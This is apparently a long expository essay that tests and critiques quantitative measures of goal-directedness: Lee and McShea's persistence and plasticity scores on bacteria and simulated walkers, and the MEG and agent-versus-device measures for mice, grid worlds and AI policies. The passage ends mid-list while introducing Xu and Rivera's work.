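Both contrasts are weaker than they look. On an open line with equal steps, P and Q are the same quantity, so bacteria with a P of 0.04 should travel about 25 times their starting distance from the goal line to reach it. The bacteria used to calculate the Q scores traveled only about 1.4 to 2 times that distance. Uneven steps may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably because Q includes only the bacteria that reached the goal line on film.

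For the person, the figures of 0.4 and above describe moves made close to the source, whereas Q covers whole searches, including the part before the person felt anything. P for whole searches, calculated from all 917 moves, is 0.31. That is not much higher than Q, which is between 0.18 and 0.25 depending on the correction for the grid.

The bacterial experiment provides somewhat better evidence that persistence and plasticity vary independently. When the goal line moved from 300 to 100, Q fell from 0.714 to 0.502, a drop of about three times its standard error, while P was almost the same in the bands just beyond the two lines (0.029 and 0.033). But this compares only two goal lines. Testing the claim would require scoring many individuals on both measures in the same setup and checking whether the two rankings agree. The demonstrations leave the claim plausible, but most of its support still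 comes from the thought experiment about the plodder and the person who advances in bursts.

In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) repeats that there are "at least these two somewhat independent dimensions" and suggests others. One is the complexity of whatever guides the system. Another is how specific its goal is, though he is unsure whether a specific or a general goal should score higher. A system that can track a small target seems more goal-directed than one that can only find a large one. But evolving the flexibility to live on many foods may be harder than evolving to exploit one, so a general goal could also deserve the higher score.

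### Which comparisons are fair

Lee and McShea hold that a comparison is meaningless when both the organism and its surroundings differ dramatically. They therefore do not conclude that the person was several times as persistent as the bacteria and a quarter to a third as plastic, as the scores would suggest if one ignored the differences between the experiments. The two setups did not engage the same capacities. Lee and McShea point out that a person immersed in a channel of MeAsp would be concerned with drowning rather than food. A fair comparison would need setups that are alike in the respects that matter to each species, and they expect such an experiment to be very hard to design.

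They do endorse comparisons in which less changes at once:

- Two related species of migrating bird could show whether the one with the larger brain is more persistent or more plastic.
- A single species could be tested under different conditions, for example *E. coli* in a steeper gradient or people when they are tired.
- Successive generations of a floor-sweeping robot could show whether the newer machine pursues its goal better.
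- Evolving lineages could show whether persistence tends to increase over time, or whether natural selection sometimes works against it because it costs too much computation.

They also suggest comparing a hungry dog with a hungry person, both seeking food, which stretches the rule considerably. McShea later wrote that quantitative comparisons are possible in some cases even "among disparate systems", citing the 2020 work. Neither demonstration supports this yet. The formulas apply to almost any set of paths, but each score describes one system pursuing one goal in one setting, and scores can be compared only when the settings match.

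### Later use of the scores

No later study seems to have applied P and Q to new data, but persistence and plasticity remain in use as concepts. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, list them first among more than two dozen traits for judging how intelligent a system is, though they assign no scores. They require both for even the lowest degree of intelligence, a standard that a thermostat meets and a piece of granite does not.

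Biologists have used an existing measure, drift, to make the kind of comparison Lee and McShea recommend. Drift is the average speed at which cells advance up a gradient. *Motile and Chemotactic Minicells and Minicell-Driven Biohybrids Engineered for Active Cargo Delivery* (2025) compares minicells, small cells without chromosomes, from several engineered strains of *E. coli* in a MeAsp gradient. Minicells from the best strain drifted at about 1 micron per second, three times as fast as those from the original strain. They also had the highest ratio of drift to swimming speed, which is close to the old chemotaxis index. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) measures drift in a similar device for bacteria that evolved in the laboratory after losing parts of their sensing machinery. Either study could have reported P and Q from the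 same tracks.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose a new score. They divide the resources a random walk would use to reach a goal by the resources the organism uses, then take the logarithm to base 10. The score is 2 if the organism uses a hundredth as much as the random walk. They apply the score to models of amoeba-like cells following a chemical and of flatworms regenerating after exposure to barium. Like P, the score compares the organism with a random mover, but it can exceed 1.

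The closest match to a controlled comparison between different systems is a computer simulation in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied four "creatures" in Lenia, a grid world in which some patterns hold together and travel. They placed each creature in the same ten environments, facing each of 360 directions, and blocked off some regions so that no information from them could reach it. Three of the four tended to turn away from these regions or go around them, while the fourth usually died when it met one.

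Cool and colleagues also disturbed the creatures at chosen points on their bodies and recorded how long each took to regain its normal shape, how distorted it became and how much its heading changed. Large heading changes occurred only during slow, distorted recoveries, so the disturbances that turned a creature most also brought it close to breaking up. They could not have found this using P, because it ignores individual disturbances.

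## Checking whether the scores are accurate and consistent

Anyone can test Lee and McShea's formulas without a microscope by applying them to an imaginary walker that moves by a fixed rule. The measure is inconsistent if the score changes while the rule stays the same, and inaccurate if something that plainly pursues nothing gets a high score. None of the calculations below come from Lee and McShea, though some use their published counts.

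### Repeating the experiment

The simplest check of consistency is to measure the same thing again. The bacteria were filmed on three days, and Lee and McShea give P separately for each. The average P over the nine bands away from the edges of the picture was 0.031 on the first day, 0.050 on the second and 0.037 on the third.

All three averages are positive, so the drift toward the attractant, MeAsp, is repeatable. Its size is less consistent, since the second day's average is nearly 60 per cent higher than the first's. If every move were independent and each day supplied a third of the moves, chance would typically shift a day's average by about 0.004, while the gap between these two days is 0.018. Successive moves are not independent, so chance shifts the averages by more than this estimate. Differences in the gradient do not obviously explain the gap, because only the third day's concentration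 differed from the others, by about 10 per cent.

The differences between bands are not repeatable. If bacteria were more persistent in some parts of the channel, the same bands should score high every day, but the correlations between the scores on different days are 0.37, 0.11 and −0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The data can show that the bacteria approached the MeAsp, but not where in the channel they were most persistent.

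### The time between readings

A walker on a line steps toward its goal with probability 0.52 and away from it with probability 0.48, regardless of its earlier steps. Its persistence, P, is 2 × 0.52 − 1, or 0.04. If the experimenter records its position only once every 101 steps and counts each stretch as one move, P rises to 0.31. This is because the walker gets 4 steps closer to the goal on average over 101 steps, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps, so it ends up closer about 66 per cent of the time.

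| Steps between readings | Share of good moves | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 0.554 | 0.11 |
| 101 | 0.657 | 0.31 |
| 1,001 | 0.897 | 0.79 |

The walker is the same in every row. If the goal is far enough away and the experimenter waits long enough between readings, even a tiny bias gives a P close to 1.

Plasticity has the same weakness. Joining the recorded positions with straight lines leaves out any wandering between them. Noonan, Fleming and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data* that this always underestimates the distance unless the animal moved in perfectly straight lines, and that the error is larger for more winding paths. With readings every 101 steps, the walker appears to travel about 8.7 steps for every 4 steps of net progress, so on long journeys a Q based on mean path lengths would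 rise from 0.04 to about 0.47.

Loosley, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *Describing Directional Cell Migration with a Characteristic Directionality Time*, argue that most measures of directed movement are not reproducible, because their values depend on the sampling interval and on measurement error. Michelot and Storey (2025), in *Scale dependence in hidden Markov models for animal movement*, conclude that researchers generally cannot compare or combine animal tracking data recorded at different rates. Dividing each step's length by its duration does not correct for the difference in rates, because it still assumes a straight path between readings.

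Using the same interval for every system makes the scores comparable in form, but the ranking can still depend on which interval the experimenter picks. For example, a second walker might choose a direction, keep to it for 11 steps, then choose again, heading toward the goal on 53 per cent of these runs. With readings at every step, the second walker has a P of 0.06, higher than the first walker's 0.04. With readings every 1,001 steps, it has a P of about 0.43, lower than the first walker's 0.79, because its long runs in the wrong direction take longer to average out.

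Neither interval is the correct one, but some intervals are clearly too short or too long. Runs of *E. coli* last about a second, according to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Collective Motion of Escherichia coli at High Cell Density* (2019), so Lee and McShea's half-second moves each cover about half a run. The camera took 30 pictures a second, and a bacterium swimming at 11.8 microns per second covers only about half a pixel between pictures. At that interval, errors in locating the cell would pull P toward zero. Very long intervals can misrepresent movement near the goal. When Michelot and Storey simulated animals drawn to a central point, readings taken far enough apart made the animals seem to keep reversing direction, although they moved smoothly.

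Loosley and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing an interval between readings. Their "directionality time" is roughly how long an observer must watch before the motion looks directed instead of random. It marks the point where the average squared distance from the start changes from growing in proportion to time, as in a random walk, to growing with the square of time, as in steady travel. A shorter directionality time means a stronger bias. It is 624 steps for the first walker, whether the readings come every step or every 101 steps, and about 3,045 steps for the second. The first walker therefore ranks as more strongly biased, as it does when the earlier scores are calculated at long intervals. The basic form of the measure requires speed and bias to stay constant.

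Researchers can sometimes convert a result from one sampling interval to another. *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks* (2026) shows how to work out what an animal's turning angles would look like if an observer kept only every second, fourth or eighth position. The method applies to one kind of random walk, so a researcher first has to know that the animal moves that way.

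### Counting only the arrivals

P and Q should agree on an open line with equal steps. But the bacteria had a P of about 0.04, while their Q was 0.714 for one goal line and 0.502 for the other. The first walker helps to explain the gap. If it steps toward the goal with probability p, its expected path from a distance d is d/(2p − 1). Q calculated from mean path lengths is therefore 2p − 1, or 0.04, the same as P.

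Lee and McShea's procedure differs from this calculation because they used medians instead of means, their bacteria started close to the goal line, and they counted only those that reached it.

Using medians instead of means explains only a little. From 10 steps away, the walker's path has a mean length of 250 steps and a median of roughly 115, so using the median raises Q to about 0.09. From 100 steps away, the median is much closer to the mean, and using it gives a Q of about 0.045.

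Counting only arrivals matters far more. For example, suppose a walker with no goal is equally likely to step either way and has five steps to reach a chosen point.

| Starting distance | Share that arrive | Path lengths of those that arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1, 3 or 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 22% | 3 or 5 | 3 |

The medians equal the starting distances, so Q is 1, the score of a perfect traveller. Walkers that wandered ran out of time and dropped out of the data. *Extreme first passage times for populations of identical rare events* (2023) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the first of many random walkers to arrive follows a nearly straight line.

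The effect weakens slowly as films get longer. The next table gives Q for the same aimless walker when it starts between 1 and 10 steps away.

| Steps allowed | Q |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.51 |

The bacteria's first score, 0.714, falls within this range, and the second, 0.502, lies just below it. The settings are roughly comparable, since the bacteria started up to 100 units from the goal line, a distance they could cover in about 12 half-second moves at full speed. Lee and McShea do not report how long the bacteria stayed on film, so the comparison cannot prove that selection produced their scores. It does show that a Q of 0.5 or 0.7 is not evidence of attraction. Lee and McShea attribute the difference in scores between the two goal lines to the concentration of MeAsp, but time on film could also explain it. In this model, Q would fall by as much if the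 time on film rose from between 10 and 15 moves to about 20.

Besides being inflated, a Q based only on arrivals cannot distinguish attraction from repulsion in walkers that step toward the goal with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. A path that reaches the goal from distance d and includes k steps away from it must also include d + k steps toward it, so its probability is p^(d+k) × (1 − p)^k, which equals p^d × [p(1 − p)]^k. The first factor is the same for every path from that distance, so it cancels out when the experimenter looks only at arrivals. The second does not change if p and 1 − p are swapped. Therefore, among walkers that arrive, those that step toward the goal 52 per cent of the time have exactly the same distribution of path lengths as those that step away from it 52 per cent of the time.

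They do differ in how many reach the goal. From 10 steps away, about 2.2 times as many of the attracted walkers arrive, whatever the time limit. Q discards this information, but an experimenter can keep it by publishing the share of arrivals alongside Q.

Lee and McShea recognise that short paths were more likely to enter their data, but they expect the missing paths to leave the slope unbiased, partly because outliers have little effect on medians. However, using medians does not correct for the absence of a whole class of long paths.

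Their rule that a track must last at least two seconds is another filter, because fast bacteria can swim out of focus before then. *ExTrack characterizes transition kinetics and diffusion in noisy single-particle tracks* describes a similar effect for molecules under a microscope. Fast molecules soon leave the field of view, so slow ones are over-represented among the long tracks. The ExTrack method reduces this bias by including the ending of each track in its model.

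### Runs without the goal

A run without MeAsp would help show whether the scores reflect the bacteria's pursuit of it. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* explains that the running and tumbling of *E. coli* amounts to a random walk when there is no chemical gradient. P should therefore be close to zero in such a run. If Q for an arbitrary goal line still came out between 0.5 and 0.7, the original scores would be little evidence that the bacteria were pursuing MeAsp. If Q fell sharply, the evidence for the bacteria's plasticity would be stronger than it is now.

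The same run would check P. Lee and McShea set the chance rate at one half because nothing blocked the channel, but a slow current could also push bacteria toward the MeAsp. If the bacteria swam equally often in every direction at 11.8 microns per second, a current of less than half a micron per second would make 52 per cent of their moves good and give a P of 0.04 without any attraction. Nothing suggests that there was such a current, and it would have had to flow the same way on all three days. Micali and colleagues, who made the films, guarded against one by subtracting the drift of particles that were not swimming.

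In *Enhanced bacterial chemotaxis in confined microchannels*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked *E. coli* on the glass floor of a lane 44 microns wide, with and without a gradient of the attractant aspartate. The cells advanced at 1.6 microns per second with the gradient and 0.2 without it, as one would hope.

Even without a gradient, the cells within 3 microns of the right-hand wall advanced at 6.2 microns per second. Near a surface, *E. coli* swims in clockwise circles and tends to keep to the right, so the cells along that wall were mostly ones already heading forward. Those along the left-hand wall moved the opposite way at 5.0 microns per second. Someone who analysed only the right-hand cells, without a control, would have mistaken this movement for strong attraction. With the gradient, the right-hand cells advanced at 14.8 microns per second, so comparing the two runs still shows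 a large effect.

A control would help with the heat search too. The experimenter could leave the heat off, choose a hidden point at random and let the person search until they touched it. The share of good moves at each distance would serve as the chance rate. This rate would reflect the person's habits of turning back from the edges and covering new ground, which a rate calculated from the grid would leave out.

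### How to measure distance

In the heat search, Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid, so even a perfect traveller's Q depends on where the experimenter puts the goals. It is 1 if the goals lie straight ahead, 0.707 if they lie on the diagonal, and 5/7, or 0.714, if the goal is 3 points across and 4 up. The bacteria also scored 0.714 for the first goal line, but this is a coincidence.

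P is more robust in this respect. It depends only on whether a move ends closer to the goal, and for a single step on an open grid, the answer is the same whether distance is measured in a straight line or along the grid. In Stevens's terms, P needs only an ordinal scale of distance, whereas Q needs a ratio scale. For example, an experimenter could reasonably measure a bacterium's distance from its goal in logarithmic units instead of microns, because the receptors of *E. coli* respond roughly to the logarithm of the concentration, as Micali and colleagues note. This would leave P for the same moves unchanged but could alter Q. Because P needs only the order of distances, it might also work in an abstract state space where an observer can tell which of two states is closer to the goal but not by how much.

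Obstacles affect both scores. Suppose the goal is just behind a long wall, and the traveller has to walk 10 steps along the wall, 2 around its end and 10 back. If the experimenter measures distance to the goal in a straight line, the first 10 steps lead away from it, so nearly half the moves on the best possible route count as bad. If the experimenter measures distance along the shortest open route, every move counts as good. The second method seems fairer, but it assumes the traveller knows about the wall, so a newcomer who sensibly walks straight up to it would lose points.

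### A ball in syrup

The tests so far check whether the scores are consistent, or whether they measure a bias accurately. The ball in the bowl is the natural test of whether the scores capture goal-directedness, which is a separate question.

In a bowl filled with thick syrup, a ball released from the side creeps to the bottom and stops there without overshooting. If the experimenter measures distance along the surface of the bowl, every move is good and the path is exactly as long as the starting distance. With R at one half, P and Q are both 1, so the ball scores higher than the bacteria and the person.

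In a dry bowl, the ball swings past the bottom many times, and about half its moves take it away from the bottom. P is then close to zero if the recording continues until the ball comes to rest, but 1 if the recording stops when the ball first reaches the bottom. Adding syrup or ending the recording earlier can therefore raise P from near zero to 1.

The correction for outside forces does not resolve this. Lee and McShea tell the experimenter to factor out forces unrelated to the goal but keep the field that guides the system toward it, and gravity could be either. If gravity guides the ball, P is 1. If gravity is an outside force, a ball that did not have the bottom as its goal would roll down just as reliably, so R is 1 and P is undefined. The experimenter has to decide whether the bottom is the ball's goal before calculating the score.

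Lee and McShea can reply that they designed the scores to grade systems that people already agree are goal-directed, not to identify such systems. On this view, it is not a flaw that the scores can't distinguish goal-directed systems from others, and the ball would not be scored at all.

One difficulty with the reply is that McShea's later work puts disputed cases on the scale. He and Babcock count the ball as minimally goal-directed, and McShea (2023) argues that most evolutionary trends would have to count as goal-directed to some degree. If the ball belongs at the bottom, a measure that places it at the top is inaccurate. We would need a criterion other than P and Q to exclude the ball if it does not belong on the scale.

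The reply also doesn't address some problems with accepted cases. Suppose two torpedoes in calm water are both pointing at an anchored ship. One can steer, and the other's rudder is jammed straight. Both go straight to the ship and score 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea are right that an experimenter need not record every disturbance, but some disturbances have to occur, or steering and good aim will get the same score.

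Moving the ship halfway through the run would distinguish the torpedoes, because only the one that can steer would follow it. The same test would not distinguish the ball from the bacterium, because the ball also follows when someone moves the bowl. P and Q measure how reliably and directly a system gets to a place. Using them to measure goal-directedness requires separate evidence that the system is pursuing that place.

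### The limits that Lee and McShea concede

Lee and McShea list many of the method's limits themselves. The basic conditions are a known, stable goal that attracts the system, and a way of responding that does not change during a run. These exclude most chases, as well as animals that learn the route or stop being hungry. Lee and McShea also concede some further limits:

- The goal and the behaviour must be observable. Human desires and the thoughts they prompt are hard to score.
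- The individuals must respond in similar ways. If 4 per cent of a population steered perfectly and the rest moved at random, P would be 0.04, the same as if every individual had a slight bias.
- Each path must be independent of the others. The Max Planck Institute found that *E. coli* follow a gradient much less well in dense suspensions, where groups of cells swirl together. A low score there may reflect crowding instead of a weak response to the attractant.
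- There must be enough data, with a range of starting distances. If every path starts equally far from the goal, the experimenter cannot calculate a slope for Q.

Lee and McShea suggest weighting moves by their angle to the goal. This would make better use of the data, but the scores would still depend on the time between readings.

### A checklist for using the scores

When comparing two systems, or one system under two conditions, the experimenter should hold these things fixed:

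- the time between readings
- how long each run lasts and what ends it
- the rules for discarding tracks
- the range of starting distances and the directions of the goals
- the way of measuring distance
- the number of individuals present and the forces acting on them

Three controls address the main problems:

- Run the experiment without the goal, analyse it in the same way and use its share of good moves as the chance rate.
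- Disturb the system or move the goal partway through some runs.
- Apply the whole procedure to a simulated random walker with the same time limit and the same rules for discarding tracks, to see what scores it produces when there is nothing to find.

A published score should come with:

- P at several intervals, with a note of any change in the ranking
- Q together with the share of runs that reached the goal, and the results from both medians and means
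- the number of moves and runs, and a margin of error that allows for successive moves being alike
- the results for separate days and individuals as well as the total
- the goal, the boundary of the system and the reasons for thinking that it pursues that goal

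## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. Predictions can be more or less accurate, so researchers have turned this test into scores for how goal-directed a system is.

Dennett contrasted two ways of predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples:

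- A falling stone follows a parabola. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that path, and Newton's laws predict the path directly.
- A thermostat is a borderline case. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.
- AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that proposes moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. This is so even though the network only reacts to the board and does not search ahead.

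### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on Dennett's idea. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is and moves one way or the other. The calculation has five steps:

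1. Model the decision. The position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Propose a goal in the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. List every level of expected utility (average success) that the mouse could achieve. For each level, find the least committed policy that achieves it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation, and the least committed one is as random as that level of success allows.
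4. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse does. Its accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves the mouse made.
5. Subtract the accuracy of a predictor that gives every available move the same probability.

In symbols:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the mouse observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, π* is any of the policies from step 3, D is a decision and n is the number of options at that decision. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π.

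Step 3 includes every level of success so that a clumsy mouse can still count as pursuing the cheese. It uses the most random policy at each level so that the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.

For this mouse, the policies in step 3 are simple. Each one goes toward the cheese with some fixed probability, whichever side the cheese is on. With logarithms to base 2, the score comes out in bits:

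- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best policy gives its moves a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. The random predictor gives them a probability of ½, whose logarithm is −1. The score is 0 − (−1), or 1 bit.
- If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best policy has an accuracy of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.722. The score is −0.722 + 1, or 0.278 bits.
- If it goes to the cheese 52 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.0012 bits.

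MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two mice are 0.69 and 0.19.

A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 because predictability raises the score only when the goal explains it. The mouse's moves are perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, and the least committed policy with that success rate turns left or right with equal probability.

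A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores a full bit, because the goal of missing the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They note that anyone who prefers a negative score can add a minus sign whenever a policy does worse than chance. Lee and McShea's persistence score, P, is already −1 for this mouse.

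### How much more goal-directed

Going towards the cheese counts as a good move, and a mouse moving at random would do it half the time, so P is easy to calculate for the same mice. The last column of the table gives the average number of decisions an observer would have to watch to collect 10 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the mouse moving at random.

| Moves toward the cheese | P | MEG per decision (bits) | Decisions for 10 bits |
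|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.278 | 36 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.0012 | about 8,700 |

Both scores put the mice in the same order, but the ratios between the mice differ. The 80 per cent mouse scores 15 times as high as the 52 per cent mouse on P, and about 240 times as high on MEG. Lee and McShea's bacteria made good moves about as often as the 52 per cent mouse, so its case is not unusual.

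The gap arises because MEG is roughly proportional to the square of P when behaviour is close to random. Halving a small P therefore cuts MEG to about a quarter.

Both ratios are valid. P can be read as the share of steered moves, and the 80 per cent mouse steers 15 times as often. MEG is the rate at which evidence of a goal builds up, and that evidence builds up about 240 times as fast. In Stevens's terms, each score is a ratio scale for its own quantity. But we can't say how many times as goal-directed one mouse is as another until somebody explains why goal-directedness should be the share of steered moves, the rate of evidence, or something else. Together, the two scores support only a ranking of the mice.

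P and MEG can even rank two mice in opposite orders if the mice have different numbers of paths to choose from. Suppose another mouse stands at a four-way junction, goes to the cheese 60 per cent of the time and divides its other moves evenly among the three wrong paths. Its P is 0.47, lower than the 0.6 of the 80 per cent mouse with two paths, but its MEG is 0.395 bits, higher than the other mouse's 0.278. A correct choice among four options is stronger evidence than a correct choice between two, whereas P is never more than 1 however many options there are.

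MEG also adds up over decisions. If the 80 per cent mouse made the same decision 100 times, it would score 27.8 bits. Comparisons therefore need either the same number of decisions or an average per decision.

However, because MEG adds up over readings, it is less sensitive than P to the time between them. The walker from the earlier tests steps toward its goal 52 per cent of the time. Over 101 steps, its MEG is 0.117 bits if the observer records every step and 0.072 bits if the observer records only the net direction at the end, while its P rises from 0.04 to 0.31.

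### What MEG guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties that any score of this kind ought to have.

MEG is never below zero, because the policies in step 3 always include uniformly random choice, and the best predictor among them can do no worse than that. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. The maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only best or only worst policy for the proposed goal.

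The score is zero when the system cannot affect the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so step 3 yields only the uniform random policy. This is also the baseline, so the difference in accuracy is zero.

Multiplying all the utilities by a nonzero number or adding a constant to them also leaves the score unchanged. This matters because utility has no natural unit. MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. In that technique, the size of the utilities determines how reliably the model mouse acts. With utilities of +1 and −1, it takes the cheese 88 per cent of the time, but with +2 and −2, it does so 98 per cent of the time. A mouse that always takes the cheese would then seem more goal-directed toward the doubled utility, although the goal is the same. MEG avoids this by using whichever level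 of reliability best fits the behaviour.

### When nobody knows the goal

Unlike Lee and McShea's scores, MEG has a version for cases where the observer does not know the goal in advance. The observer chooses a set of candidate goals, calculates MEG for each and keeps the highest score. If the observer suspects only that the mouse cares about the cheese in some way, the candidates are effectively that it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or is indifferent to it.

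MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the nearer outcome as toward the distant one. An observer therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. If a system is pursuing something a week away, the observer can find evidence of a goal in what it brings about a day from now.

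But widening the search for goals can inflate the score. If the candidates include goals about the system's own actions, any system that acts deterministically gets the maximum score, because it behaves exactly as if it wanted to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model with respect to the text it produces. A score can also be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed toward a goal that nobody thought to include.

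They also note that calculating MEG requires running different policies in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The calculation may take too much computing power for large problems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places.

### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top edge between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The goal square is worth +10, the cliff squares −10 and all others −1.

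One experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy at each size. The known-goal score uses the true rewards, while the unknown-goal score comes from searching the many reward functions that a small neural network can represent.

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
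| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score falls by about half, though not steadily. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies succeed at it. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and this behaviour looks like pursuing a smaller, harder goal. With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score, provided the network can represent the true rewards. The measured score was lower because the search can miss the best candidate, and MacDermott and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

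The other experiment mixed random moves into the optimal policy. Both scores fell almost to zero as the share of random moves rose to 90 per cent, as they should. But with only 10 per cent random moves, the known-goal score had already fallen to 2.4, while the unknown-goal score was 26.1.

The likely reason is that MEG assumes a least committed policy, which makes minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely. The policy in the experiment was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else, so it probably fell often and got little reward. The least committed policy that gets equally little reward is close to random, so it is a bad predictor of a policy that steadily pursues the goal on 90 per cent of moves. A low score can therefore mean that a system's mistakes don't fit MEG's assumption, even if the system pursues the proposed goal on nearly every move.

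### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal's predictions with those of random choice, whereas Dennett's falling stone is a poor candidate for having goals because physics predicts its behaviour better than a goal does. This difference allows the ball in a bowl of syrup to score as high on MEG as the perfect mouse. If an observer models each of the ball's movements as a choice between up and down, the ball always "chooses" down and scores 1 bit per movement.

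Orseau and colleagues set the goal against a mechanical rival instead. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. They give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start and update them with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + B)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the candidate goals, and B is its probability averaged over the candidate rules.

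The test case was a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the goals. The rules determined each move from the triangle's last move and what was in the square in front of it, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. Both descriptions allowed for errors. In the table, a lower number means the description predicted the path better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
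|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing balloons midway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The verdicts mostly match intuition. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts the wall-follower's behaviour better than the goal of avoiding walls does. The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional switches. Without that allowance, its agent figure was 92.1, worse than the device figure.

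These probabilities do not measure degrees of goal-directedness. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms, so exponentiating the difference between two columns gives the odds. The odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the direct path and about 98,000 to 1 for the detour. The odds are higher for the detour because it took longer and gave the observer more evidence, not because the triangle pursued its balloon more strongly. The random path comes out as 92 per cent likely to be a device, although chance would predict it better than either description does.

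The result also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. With about 3,800 equally likely goals instead of four, the direct path would favour neither description, if none of the added goals fitted it. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They also describe an ideal version that includes every computable rule and gives more weight to shorter programs. One of these rules is a planning program with a goal written into it, so an agent description can outscore the device descriptions by no more than the penalty for the planner's length, however long the observer watches. Penalising slow programs as well weakens this limit.

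Later work questioned whether behaviour can separate the two kinds of system at all. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) reports that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal in some imagined environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves this by constructing such an environment, in which the system has a three-in-four chance of success at every step until it departs from its actual behaviour, after which it can never succeed again. Under this construction, the triangle running in circles counts as a perfect agent that believes it must run in circles.

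McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for telling agents from other systems by their behaviour. It is less damaging to a score than to a yes-or-no test. Orseau and colleagues test whether a short list of plausible goals predicts behaviour better than mechanical rules, rather than whether some goal fits, and MEG can exclude goals about the system's own actions. Both methods rely on the observer to decide which goals are plausible. McGregor and colleagues agree that explaining a real system by their artificial goals would rarely help, and they say their framework cannot yet identify the better explanations.

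They also describe a case in which random behaviour is the best way to pursue a goal. A driver wants to turn off a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and the driver has no memory. The driver's best policy is to turn with probability ½ at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This policy is uniformly random, so its MEG is zero.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. They check whether those states can stand for beliefs about hidden facts, and whether the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. A system either passes or fails this check, so the check doesn't measure degrees of goal-directedness.

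### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a score that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is nearly optimal for many different reward functions. Their starting point is three ways of producing a policy:

- Pick a policy at random.
- Pick a reward function at random, then find a nearly optimal policy for it.
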